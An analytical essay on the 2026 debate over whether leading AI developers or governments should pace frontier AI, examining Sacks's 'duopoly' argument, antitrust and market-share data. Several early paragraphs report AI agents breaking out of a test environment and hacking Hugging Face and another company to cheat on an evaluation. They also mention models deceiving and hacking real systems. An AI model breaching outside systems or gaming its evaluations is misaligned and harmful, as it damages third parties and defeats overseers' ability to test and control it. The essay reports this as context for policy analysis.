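# Self-governance by leading AI developers versus state regulation: the "duopoly" argument and its critics

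## The companies, the calls to slow down and the terms of the dispute

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The four most often named in the United States are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and which is now the AI business of his company SpaceX. Meta and several Chinese companies also train large models. In 2026 the heads of some of these companies began to say publicly that AI was improving faster than safety work and that the leading developers should slow down together.

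The dispute that followed is mostly about who should be in charge of slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to let rival companies coordinate legally. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are so clearly ahead that they can stop on their own under existing law. Other critics trust neither arrangement and want a public authority to set the limits.

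### Kinds of restraint

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models. Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable models advance, without necessarily stopping. Amodei wants pacing and rejects a pause.

Either one could come about through self-regulation, state regulation or co-regulation, which differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who punishes a company that doesn't. Under self-regulation the industry does all of this itself. Under state regulation a public authority makes binding rules and enforces them. Under co-regulation companies or private bodies write the rules or do the checking, but a public authority has the power to enforce them. Punishment is usually the clearest difference. A company that breaks its own published promise may lose some reputation, and perhaps some staff and customers, while a company that breaks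 a binding rule can face fines or a court order.

Product liability, which Sacks relies on, doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It is a maker's legal duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Courts apply it case by case after the harm, and nobody has to approve the product beforehand.

### June 2026: AI that builds its successors

The year's calls for restraint effectively began with *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic post that Scientific American dated to 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote about "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people driving each step. They thought the industry had not reached that point but might do so soon. Part of their evidence was that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers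 were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years (Fortune, 2026). The volume of code is a weak proxy for research progress. Anthropic conceded something similar, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (yohasebe, 2026), when it named research taste and alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend) as the parts of the work that were still hardest for AI.

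Anthropic wanted "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier work to exist, so that society and alignment research could keep up. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprinted a passage saying that the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need. Anthropic would support an international pause if it was coordinated, and it wanted developers to be able to verify one another's compliance. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reported the company's reason, that one developer pausing alone would have limited effect.

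Fortune described the post as urging an industrywide pause, which overstates it, because the post argued only for the option to pause. Fortune also noted the timing, as Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives has followed every later proposal.

In the same week, OpenAI said that democratic governments must set the rules. It had already warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Both companies had therefore accepted in principle that the matter was too large for one firm, but they had not said what a government should do.

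The US government was also a difficult partner. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The government could act quickly, though not in the way Amodei had in mind. That June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

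### July 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

Until July the case for slowing down rested largely on forecasts. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the agents did this to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents also got into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

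The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They reached production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

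The lasting harm seems to have been small. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and it rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. People were alarmed because the agents had attacked outside companies without any person telling them to. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

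On 23 July, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. They cited the incident as an example of why the bill was needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Altman added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

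A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

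The letter's signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, and in July it still saw the government as leading the work. Its statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), said that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government".

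The wider industry was less united than the number of signatures suggests. Another open letter that summer defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own response, in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models stronger than American ones and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights. Any plan to pace frontier development has to deal with open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies of it.

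### Amodei's September plan

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) set off the present dispute with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei had earlier asked only for the option to slow down, but now argued that the industry should immediately start slowing the rate at which it improves its models.

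Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. That swarm did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The argument for acting soon depends rather heavily on these figures, which reflect his worry rather than any measurement.

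One objection to slowing down is that people called for a pause in 2023 and nothing terrible happened when they were ignored. Amodei replied that a slowdown made little sense then because the models were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers. Current models show deception, cheating and hacking, so researchers could use the extra time. Amodei argued that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Training would continue during the slowdown, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

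The plan has three parts, which Amodei said need not come strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from outside the company, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.
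- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The government's role is different in each part. Amodei wanted it to compel companies to accept the evaluators. Anthropic's own version is fairly concrete. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes evaluators with desks, badges, company laptops and a right to publish their findings. Yet as long as the arrangement stays voluntary, it is self-regulation with an outside checker, because Anthropic writes the commitments, the evaluators check them, and nobody has the power to punish violations.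 A legal requirement with penalties would make the same arrangement co-regulation.

The government's main role in coordination among companies would be to permit it. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks, on its face, like the kind of agreement the law is meant to prevent. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, by which he meant a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations. Government mediation would help, but as Constantin paraphrased the essay, governments need not take part in the talks as long as they allow them. The state has a smaller role here than anywhere else in the plan, though this part would set the speed of AI development. With China and other authoritarian states,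 by contrast, governments would have to negotiate themselves.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would provide more time while letting the developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. That makes the plan easier for companies to accept. It is also how one would expect a cartel to describe itself, as critics soon noted.

By November the emphasis had shifted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the middle part as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and outlined legislation to do it. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to keep AI systems from building their successors entirely on their own, and would provide for pacing the frontier more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded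 evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a commitment of 29 September, had advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

### The replies and the question in dispute

Altman agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). According to Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Trump believed no regulation was needed. Noah thought the president was foolish to say so, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution either.

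Two days after the essay, Altman went further and said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

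Both liberal and conservative critics distrust the waiver. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*, called it a ruse. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative Patriot Post, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended in order to form a cartel. Critics can oppose the waiver for different reasons, such as believing that the companies should restrain themselves without it or that they should not set the pace at all.

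Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took the second view. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. That seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to any limit on the pace of AI, which someone has to write, check and enforce with penalties. If the companies are to do this by agreement, antitrust law determines how much they may agree on. If each company is to restrain itself for fear of lawsuits, product liability has to be strong enough to deter it. If a public authority is to do it, a legislature has to give that authority the power. The dispute is over who should restrain frontier AI development and under which of these bodies of law.

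## The duopoly argument, premise by premise

David Sacks replied to Amodei on X the day the essay came out. Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March. In a Bloomberg interview two days later, he called the AI industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The post and the interview

The post went up on Saturday 12 September, at least in American time zones, although press reports disagree about the date. The News International's *Trump AI adviser David Sacks tells Anthropic, OpenAI to slow down* (2026) gives a Saturday, The Patriot Post a Friday, and IT之家's *美国总统科技顾问委员会主席炮轰 OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026) Monday 14 September. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, which for this post gives 03:14 UTC on the 13th. Friday would also be too early because the post replies to the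 essay, which Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, dates to the Saturday.

Sacks's main point was that the companies asking for a slowdown set the pace themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in adoption, growth and model strength, he argued, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his post as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) "is for you to agree not to build it".

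Sacks's post repeatedly told the companies to stop pretending, first that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and also that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Josh Marshall's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, in Talking Points Memo, quotes the line about product liability. Sacks also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies still insisted on their own regulatory framework, he argued, that would show "another bid for regulatory capture".

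Sacks argues that lawsuits and customers already discipline the companies. He says a developer whose model contributed to a major cyber incident could face steep product-liability claims, and that customers like predictable products, whether one calls that alignment or good product design. Sacks also discussed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the post. According to The News International, he asked how the story had spread so fast from an account with no apparent history, and who had introduced Coxon to the *Wall Street Journal*.

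凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) gives a detailed account, in Chinese, of the Bloomberg interview. Sacks said that companies have a basic duty to make their own products safe and should not ask for an exemption from antitrust law or liability in return. To him, it felt like bargaining. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that AI companies must bear product liability and could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* explains the word "duopoly" by saying that the two companies lead in market share, revenue growth and model capability.

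Sacks also conceded to Bloomberg that the United States should have some transparency and audit standards, as long as the auditors were independent and had no cosy ties to any AI company. That is much of what Amodei wanted. The Patriot Post notes that the September essay asks Congress to require "transparency" and "third-party auditing". Legal audit standards would also go beyond self-regulation. The two men still disagree about the waiver, approval before release, and who counts as independent.

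It is less clear that Amodei wants an approval process. In August, Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In July, Amodei had called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A law can require tests without letting an official hold up a release, though a testing requirement could fairly easily grow into an approval process.

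### The argument in steps

Put together from the post and the interview, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier.
2. If both refrain from building the systems they fear, nobody builds them.
3. Each company can refrain without anyone's permission, and making its own product safe is its duty anyway.
4. The companies can do this without a suspension of antitrust law.
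5. Product liability and customers already punish unsafe products.

Sacks concludes that the companies need neither a waiver nor an approval process, and that a company demanding either is probably acting in its own interest.

The argument depends heavily on step 2, which Sacks did little to support. Step 2 is also hard to reconcile with his earlier comments about open-weight models. In July Sacks said on the All-In podcast that labelling Chinese open models as stolen technology would put a "dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his explanation that developers anywhere can download such a model and train it further, as the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had done with China's Kimi K2.5. If these competitors are strong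 enough to worry Anthropic, it is hard to see why they would stop when Anthropic stops. Sacks could answer that they are too far behind to build superintelligence themselves. In that case, restraint by the two leaders would delay superintelligence only until the others caught up. That delay might be well worth having, but it falls short of what Sacks claims in step 2.

Sacks also answered a somewhat different proposal from the one Amodei had made. Amodei wanted companies to keep training models, but more slowly, while Sacks invited them not to build superintelligence. Agreeing not to build it would be fairly simple, although the two companies would still have to settle what counts as superintelligence. To slow down, they would need a measure of speed, a baseline, and some knowledge of each other's plans. That would require more discussion between the rivals, and Amodei wanted the waiver for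 those discussions.

Companies are free to refrain, as step 3 claims, since nobody forces them to train or release a larger model. But the duty to make products safe doesn't cover everything the companies fear, because a developer can keep a dangerous model off the market and still use it internally to build the next one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's own tests, and no customer was using them.

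Step 5 doesn't depend on a duopoly. If the threat of lawsuits makes developers careful enough, it should work on ten of them as well as on two. Sacks has made two separate arguments, one that the leaders can stop by themselves and another that the law already gives every developer a reason to take care. Either could fail without the other. Marshall shows how someone might accept only the second. He disparages Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because the large technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to bear the costs of their products.

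The inference about motive is weaker than the rest. A company trying to protect its lead might well ask for an antitrust waiver, but so would a sincere company whose lawyers had warned it about talking to competitors. The legal worry had a basis, since consumers sued over the alleged slowdown pact six days after Sacks's post. Sacks had also reached his conclusion long before anyone asked for this waiver. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) reported the attack in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern.

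The breadth of the request tells us more than the fact that someone made it. Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which fits the charge of self-interest better. The complaint about liability has less behind it, at least as regards the essay. The Patriot Post, which sides with Sacks, says that the essay never mentions product liability. The column treats the silence as suspicious, but it also means that Amodei did not use the essay to ask for protection from lawsuits. (Erick Erickson, whose name is on the column, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it.)

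### Two similar views that Sacks does not hold

Some people think AI developers should govern themselves because they know the most about the technology and can act fastest. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made this case on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. He said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, and that the industry could get the rules roughly right before the government put a structure around them. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, grants that the companies are expert at growing more capable AIs but argues that this expertise shouldn't give them a veto over efforts to shut the work down.

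Sacks's argument rests on responsibility rather than expertise. A company must answer for what it sells, however well it understands the product, and a court can judge the result afterwards. He doesn't defer to the developers' own experts about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to The News International. On Schmidt's view, such a warning from inside a leading developer should carry a lot of weight. But Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

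The other view is that a concentrated industry is safer because fewer companies are racing. Its best-known formal version is probably *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each team is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first, and adding teams can raise the risk of disaster. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes roughly the opposite view. Axios reported that in July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a handful of companies and governments controlling the future.

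On this question Sacks is closer to Zuckerberg. In August 2025 he said it would be good to see more American companies competing in open models, and Fortune (2025) described him as expecting many specialised products instead of one superintelligence that captures all the value. Sacks treats the duopoly as a fact about the market in 2026 and hasn't called it a good thing. But his argument works only while the duopoly lasts, because every strong new competitor he would welcome is another company that has to refrain.

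### What "agree" could mean

In the same post, Sacks told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence and mocked them for wanting to form a cartel. Whether these positions are consistent depends on what agreeing involves.

It could mean only that each company decides for itself, in which case one of them may slow down alone. The claims about permission and antitrust law are then easy to defend, because a company acting alone has made no deal that would need an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done this on a small scale, OpenAI by delaying Astra and Anthropic by promising unconditionally to admit evaluators. A longer delay would be expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recoup much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay cuts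 into that period.

The larger problem with slowing alone is that the other company can carry on. Anthropic said in June that a developer pausing by itself would have limited effect. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July had the same worry, and Willison lists intense competitive pressure among their reasons for asking the US government to support an international effort.

Both companies could also slow down without making a deal, each holding back for as long as it saw the other doing so. The duopoly premise supports Sacks's argument most in this case, because one rival is much easier to watch than ten, and each company knows that speeding up would probably provoke the other to do the same. Altman's response to Amodei came fairly close to this when he promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI and said the company would not wait for an exemption.

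For parallel restraint to last, though, each company has to be able to see what the other is doing. Releases are public but training runs mostly are not, so one company could finish a new model before its rival discovered that it had kept going. Outside evaluators with a right to publish could help. Sacks rejects the evaluator Amodei had in mind, although he could consistently ask for a different one. The companies could also publicly announce their intentions to each other, but that would make it harder to deny that they have a deal. The consumers' lawsuit that Stan described treats such statements as evidence of an illegal agreement.

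The remaining possibility is an explicit pact, with a stated limit, a way of checking compliance and some consequence for breaking it. A pact would give each company the best reason to expect the other to stop too. Parallel restraint might hold for a while between two companies that could observe each other closely. But step 2 requires them to keep refraining even when one thinks it could pull ahead, and they seem to need a pact for that. A pact is also the option for which Sacks can least assume that antitrust law is no obstacle.

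The argument therefore looks stronger than it is if "agree" changes meaning partway through. If each company decides on its own, neither needs a waiver, but neither has much assurance that the other will stop. If they make a pact, they have that assurance, but Sacks is then asking for something very like the cartel he mocked. He would be consistent if he thinks that existing law already allows a pact not to build a dangerous product, and that the companies want the waiver to cover something more. That claim about antitrust law would need a legal argument, which Sacks does not give in his remarks about "pretending".

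### The argument as a challenge to the companies' sincerity

Sacks may have meant the post as a dare rather than a policy proposal. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reads it as a challenge to the companies to explain why they haven't stopped if they believe what they say about the danger. On this reading the gap in step 2 matters less, because Sacks would only have to show that people who believed their own warnings would have tried a voluntary stop, not that it would work.

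The challenge is reasonable, and people with very different politics have made it. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg asking them to "stand by your words" and pause. He cited OpenAI's promise that if its AI reached a "critical" threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards, and he argued that AI had now reached such a threshold. Unlike Sacks, Sanders said the Senate would act if the companies did not.

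But refusing to stop unilaterally doesn't show that a company is bluffing, because a sincere company would also keep going if it believed that stopping would only hand the lead to somebody less careful. Sacks's question is a better test of sincerity when applied to steps that are useful even if nobody else takes them. The companies' record on these is mixed. Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators and OpenAI's delay of Astra count in their favour, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's planned sale of shares to the public. Delaying the sale would have cost Anthropic money without obviously making AI safer, so the decision not to delay is better evidence about the company's priorities than about whether Amodei believes the warnings.

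Knowing whether the companies are sincere would not settle who should restrain them. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still thought the industry could not be trusted to police itself, because doing so conflicts with its interests. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If Sacks is right that the companies are bluffing, the case for leaving restraint to them is weaker still, since companies that invent dangers for commercial advantage are unlikely to give up that advantage out of duty. Product liability would then have to provide almost all the restraint.

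Sacks can accept this more easily than most people in the dispute because he doesn't share the fear. In the Bloomberg interview, according to 凤凰网, he opposed an industrywide slowdown even though he had just told the two leaders that they were free to slow down. Whether Anthropic and OpenAI could keep superintelligence from arriving matters mainly to people who think Amodei may be right about the danger. The answer depends first on whether they are the only companies that would have to stop.

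## Are two companies really the frontier?

A duopoly is a market with two sellers, but people also use the word for a market that two sellers dominate. Sacks presumably meant the latter, since Google and others sell AI models too. But a company with only 2% of the market could still undermine a pause by building the system that the two leaders had agreed not to build.

It helps to distinguish who earns the money, who has the most capable models, and who could catch up if the leaders stopped. Sacks cited market share and model strength, but his argument depends mostly on whether anyone else could catch up.

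### Revenue and use

The duopoly claim is strongest on revenue. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Anthropic received 55% of business spending on model APIs (the interfaces through which software calls a model) in September 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier, the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

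All other developers share the remaining 5% of spending. Open-weight models get 4% of spending but 19% of usage because they are cheaper. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) gives the average price of a million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) as $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gets 61% of American businesses' spending on open models. DeepSeek gets 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. If these figures all cover the same spending, Moonshot has about 2.4% of the business market and Llama about 0.3%. SpaceXAI and the remaining closed developers would share the other 1%.

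Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every seller's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Menlo's shares give

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067,

and the missing 5% could add at most 25. The merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.5 here. The previous year's shares work out to about 3.5 firms, so "duopoly" is a fair description of this market and a better one than it was in 2025.

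Another survey puts Google ahead of Anthropic. Matt Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platform 162 businesses mainly used in August to run their AI agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic only 11%. The index for these shares is between roughly 1,800 and 2,100, depending on how the other platforms divide the rest. That is equivalent to about five equal firms. The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because Menlo measures spending while Marshall counts companies, and a company can pay Anthropic for a model and run it on another company's platform. But whether Google belongs in the leading group depends on which survey is used.

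Total revenue also supports Sacks. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The earlier, higher figure for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the gap would be smaller if both companies' revenue were counted the same way. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put their combined run rate at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

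### Capability

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. This was the closest Google had come to the top since February. Its early-September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 157. Sacks's premise was therefore closer to the truth when he stated it in mid-September than a month later.

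A three-point gap is small but probably real. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%, and Fable 5.1 had the same score as Google's model. It also reported that Anthropic had moved ahead again, with a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Other indexes rank the models differently. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Astra, Argon and Fable 5.1, all at 53. Taken literally, those scores put Kimi's developer, Moonshot, ahead of OpenAI. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index. Rankings that change this much in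 six weeks can't establish that exactly two companies make up the frontier.

It is less clear whether SpaceXAI and Meta are at the frontier. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" at the leading edge and Meta among the followers. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models.

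### Who has the means to catch up

Few newcomers could afford to stay at the frontier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its computing spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's share prospectus lists $146.6 billion of cash and credit and about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing.

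Some companies outside the supposed duopoly own the computers on which Anthropic depends. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and is getting about 3.5 gigawatts' worth of Google's own chips, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It is also the biggest customer of SpaceX's AI business, as Parekh (2026) notes in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI*. If Anthropic stopped training, these suppliers would still have their data centres and could use some of the idle machines for their own models if their contracts allowed it. Hiring researchers would probably be less of an obstacle, since they can change employers much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

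Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot ran out of capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July. Publishing the weights eases that problem because other organisations can then run the model on their own machines, but it doesn't give Moonshot more computers for training its next model.

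### Does the industry tend towards monopoly?

If the costs of AI push the industry towards one or two firms, the duopoly might last long enough for Sacks's purposes. Legal scholars disagree about this.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but they all depend on lower layers that a few entrenched companies control. Narechania had already argued that machine learning resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

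Markets tend to concentrate when setting up is expensive and each extra unit is cheap. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would only drive the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building. Similarly, training a frontier model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. User data could reinforce the effect, since more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users.

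Goldstein and Salib don't think this describes AI. In their view, training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. They attribute this to steadily more efficient algorithms and to the power law by which capability grows with computing power. They also think user data has lost much of its importance, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning. A model practises on problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without a billion users, and learns from its correct answers.

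Critics of the duopoly argument may be too confident that having many users is no longer an advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which would restore that advantage. Menlo's market-share figures also show business spending becoming more concentrated, but open models nearly doubled their share of usage in the same year, from 11% to 19%. Both trends can continue for some time if customers pay a lot for the best model and use cheap ones for everything else.

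Whether a pause would work depends more on whether rivals can catch up quickly than on how revenue is divided. If Goldstein and Salib are right, rivals will always be about half a year behind, which is good for customers but weakens Sacks's argument. Narechania and Sitaraman also give him little support, because the most concentrated layers they describe are chips and cloud computing, and Anthropic and OpenAI dominate neither.

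### How far behind the followers are

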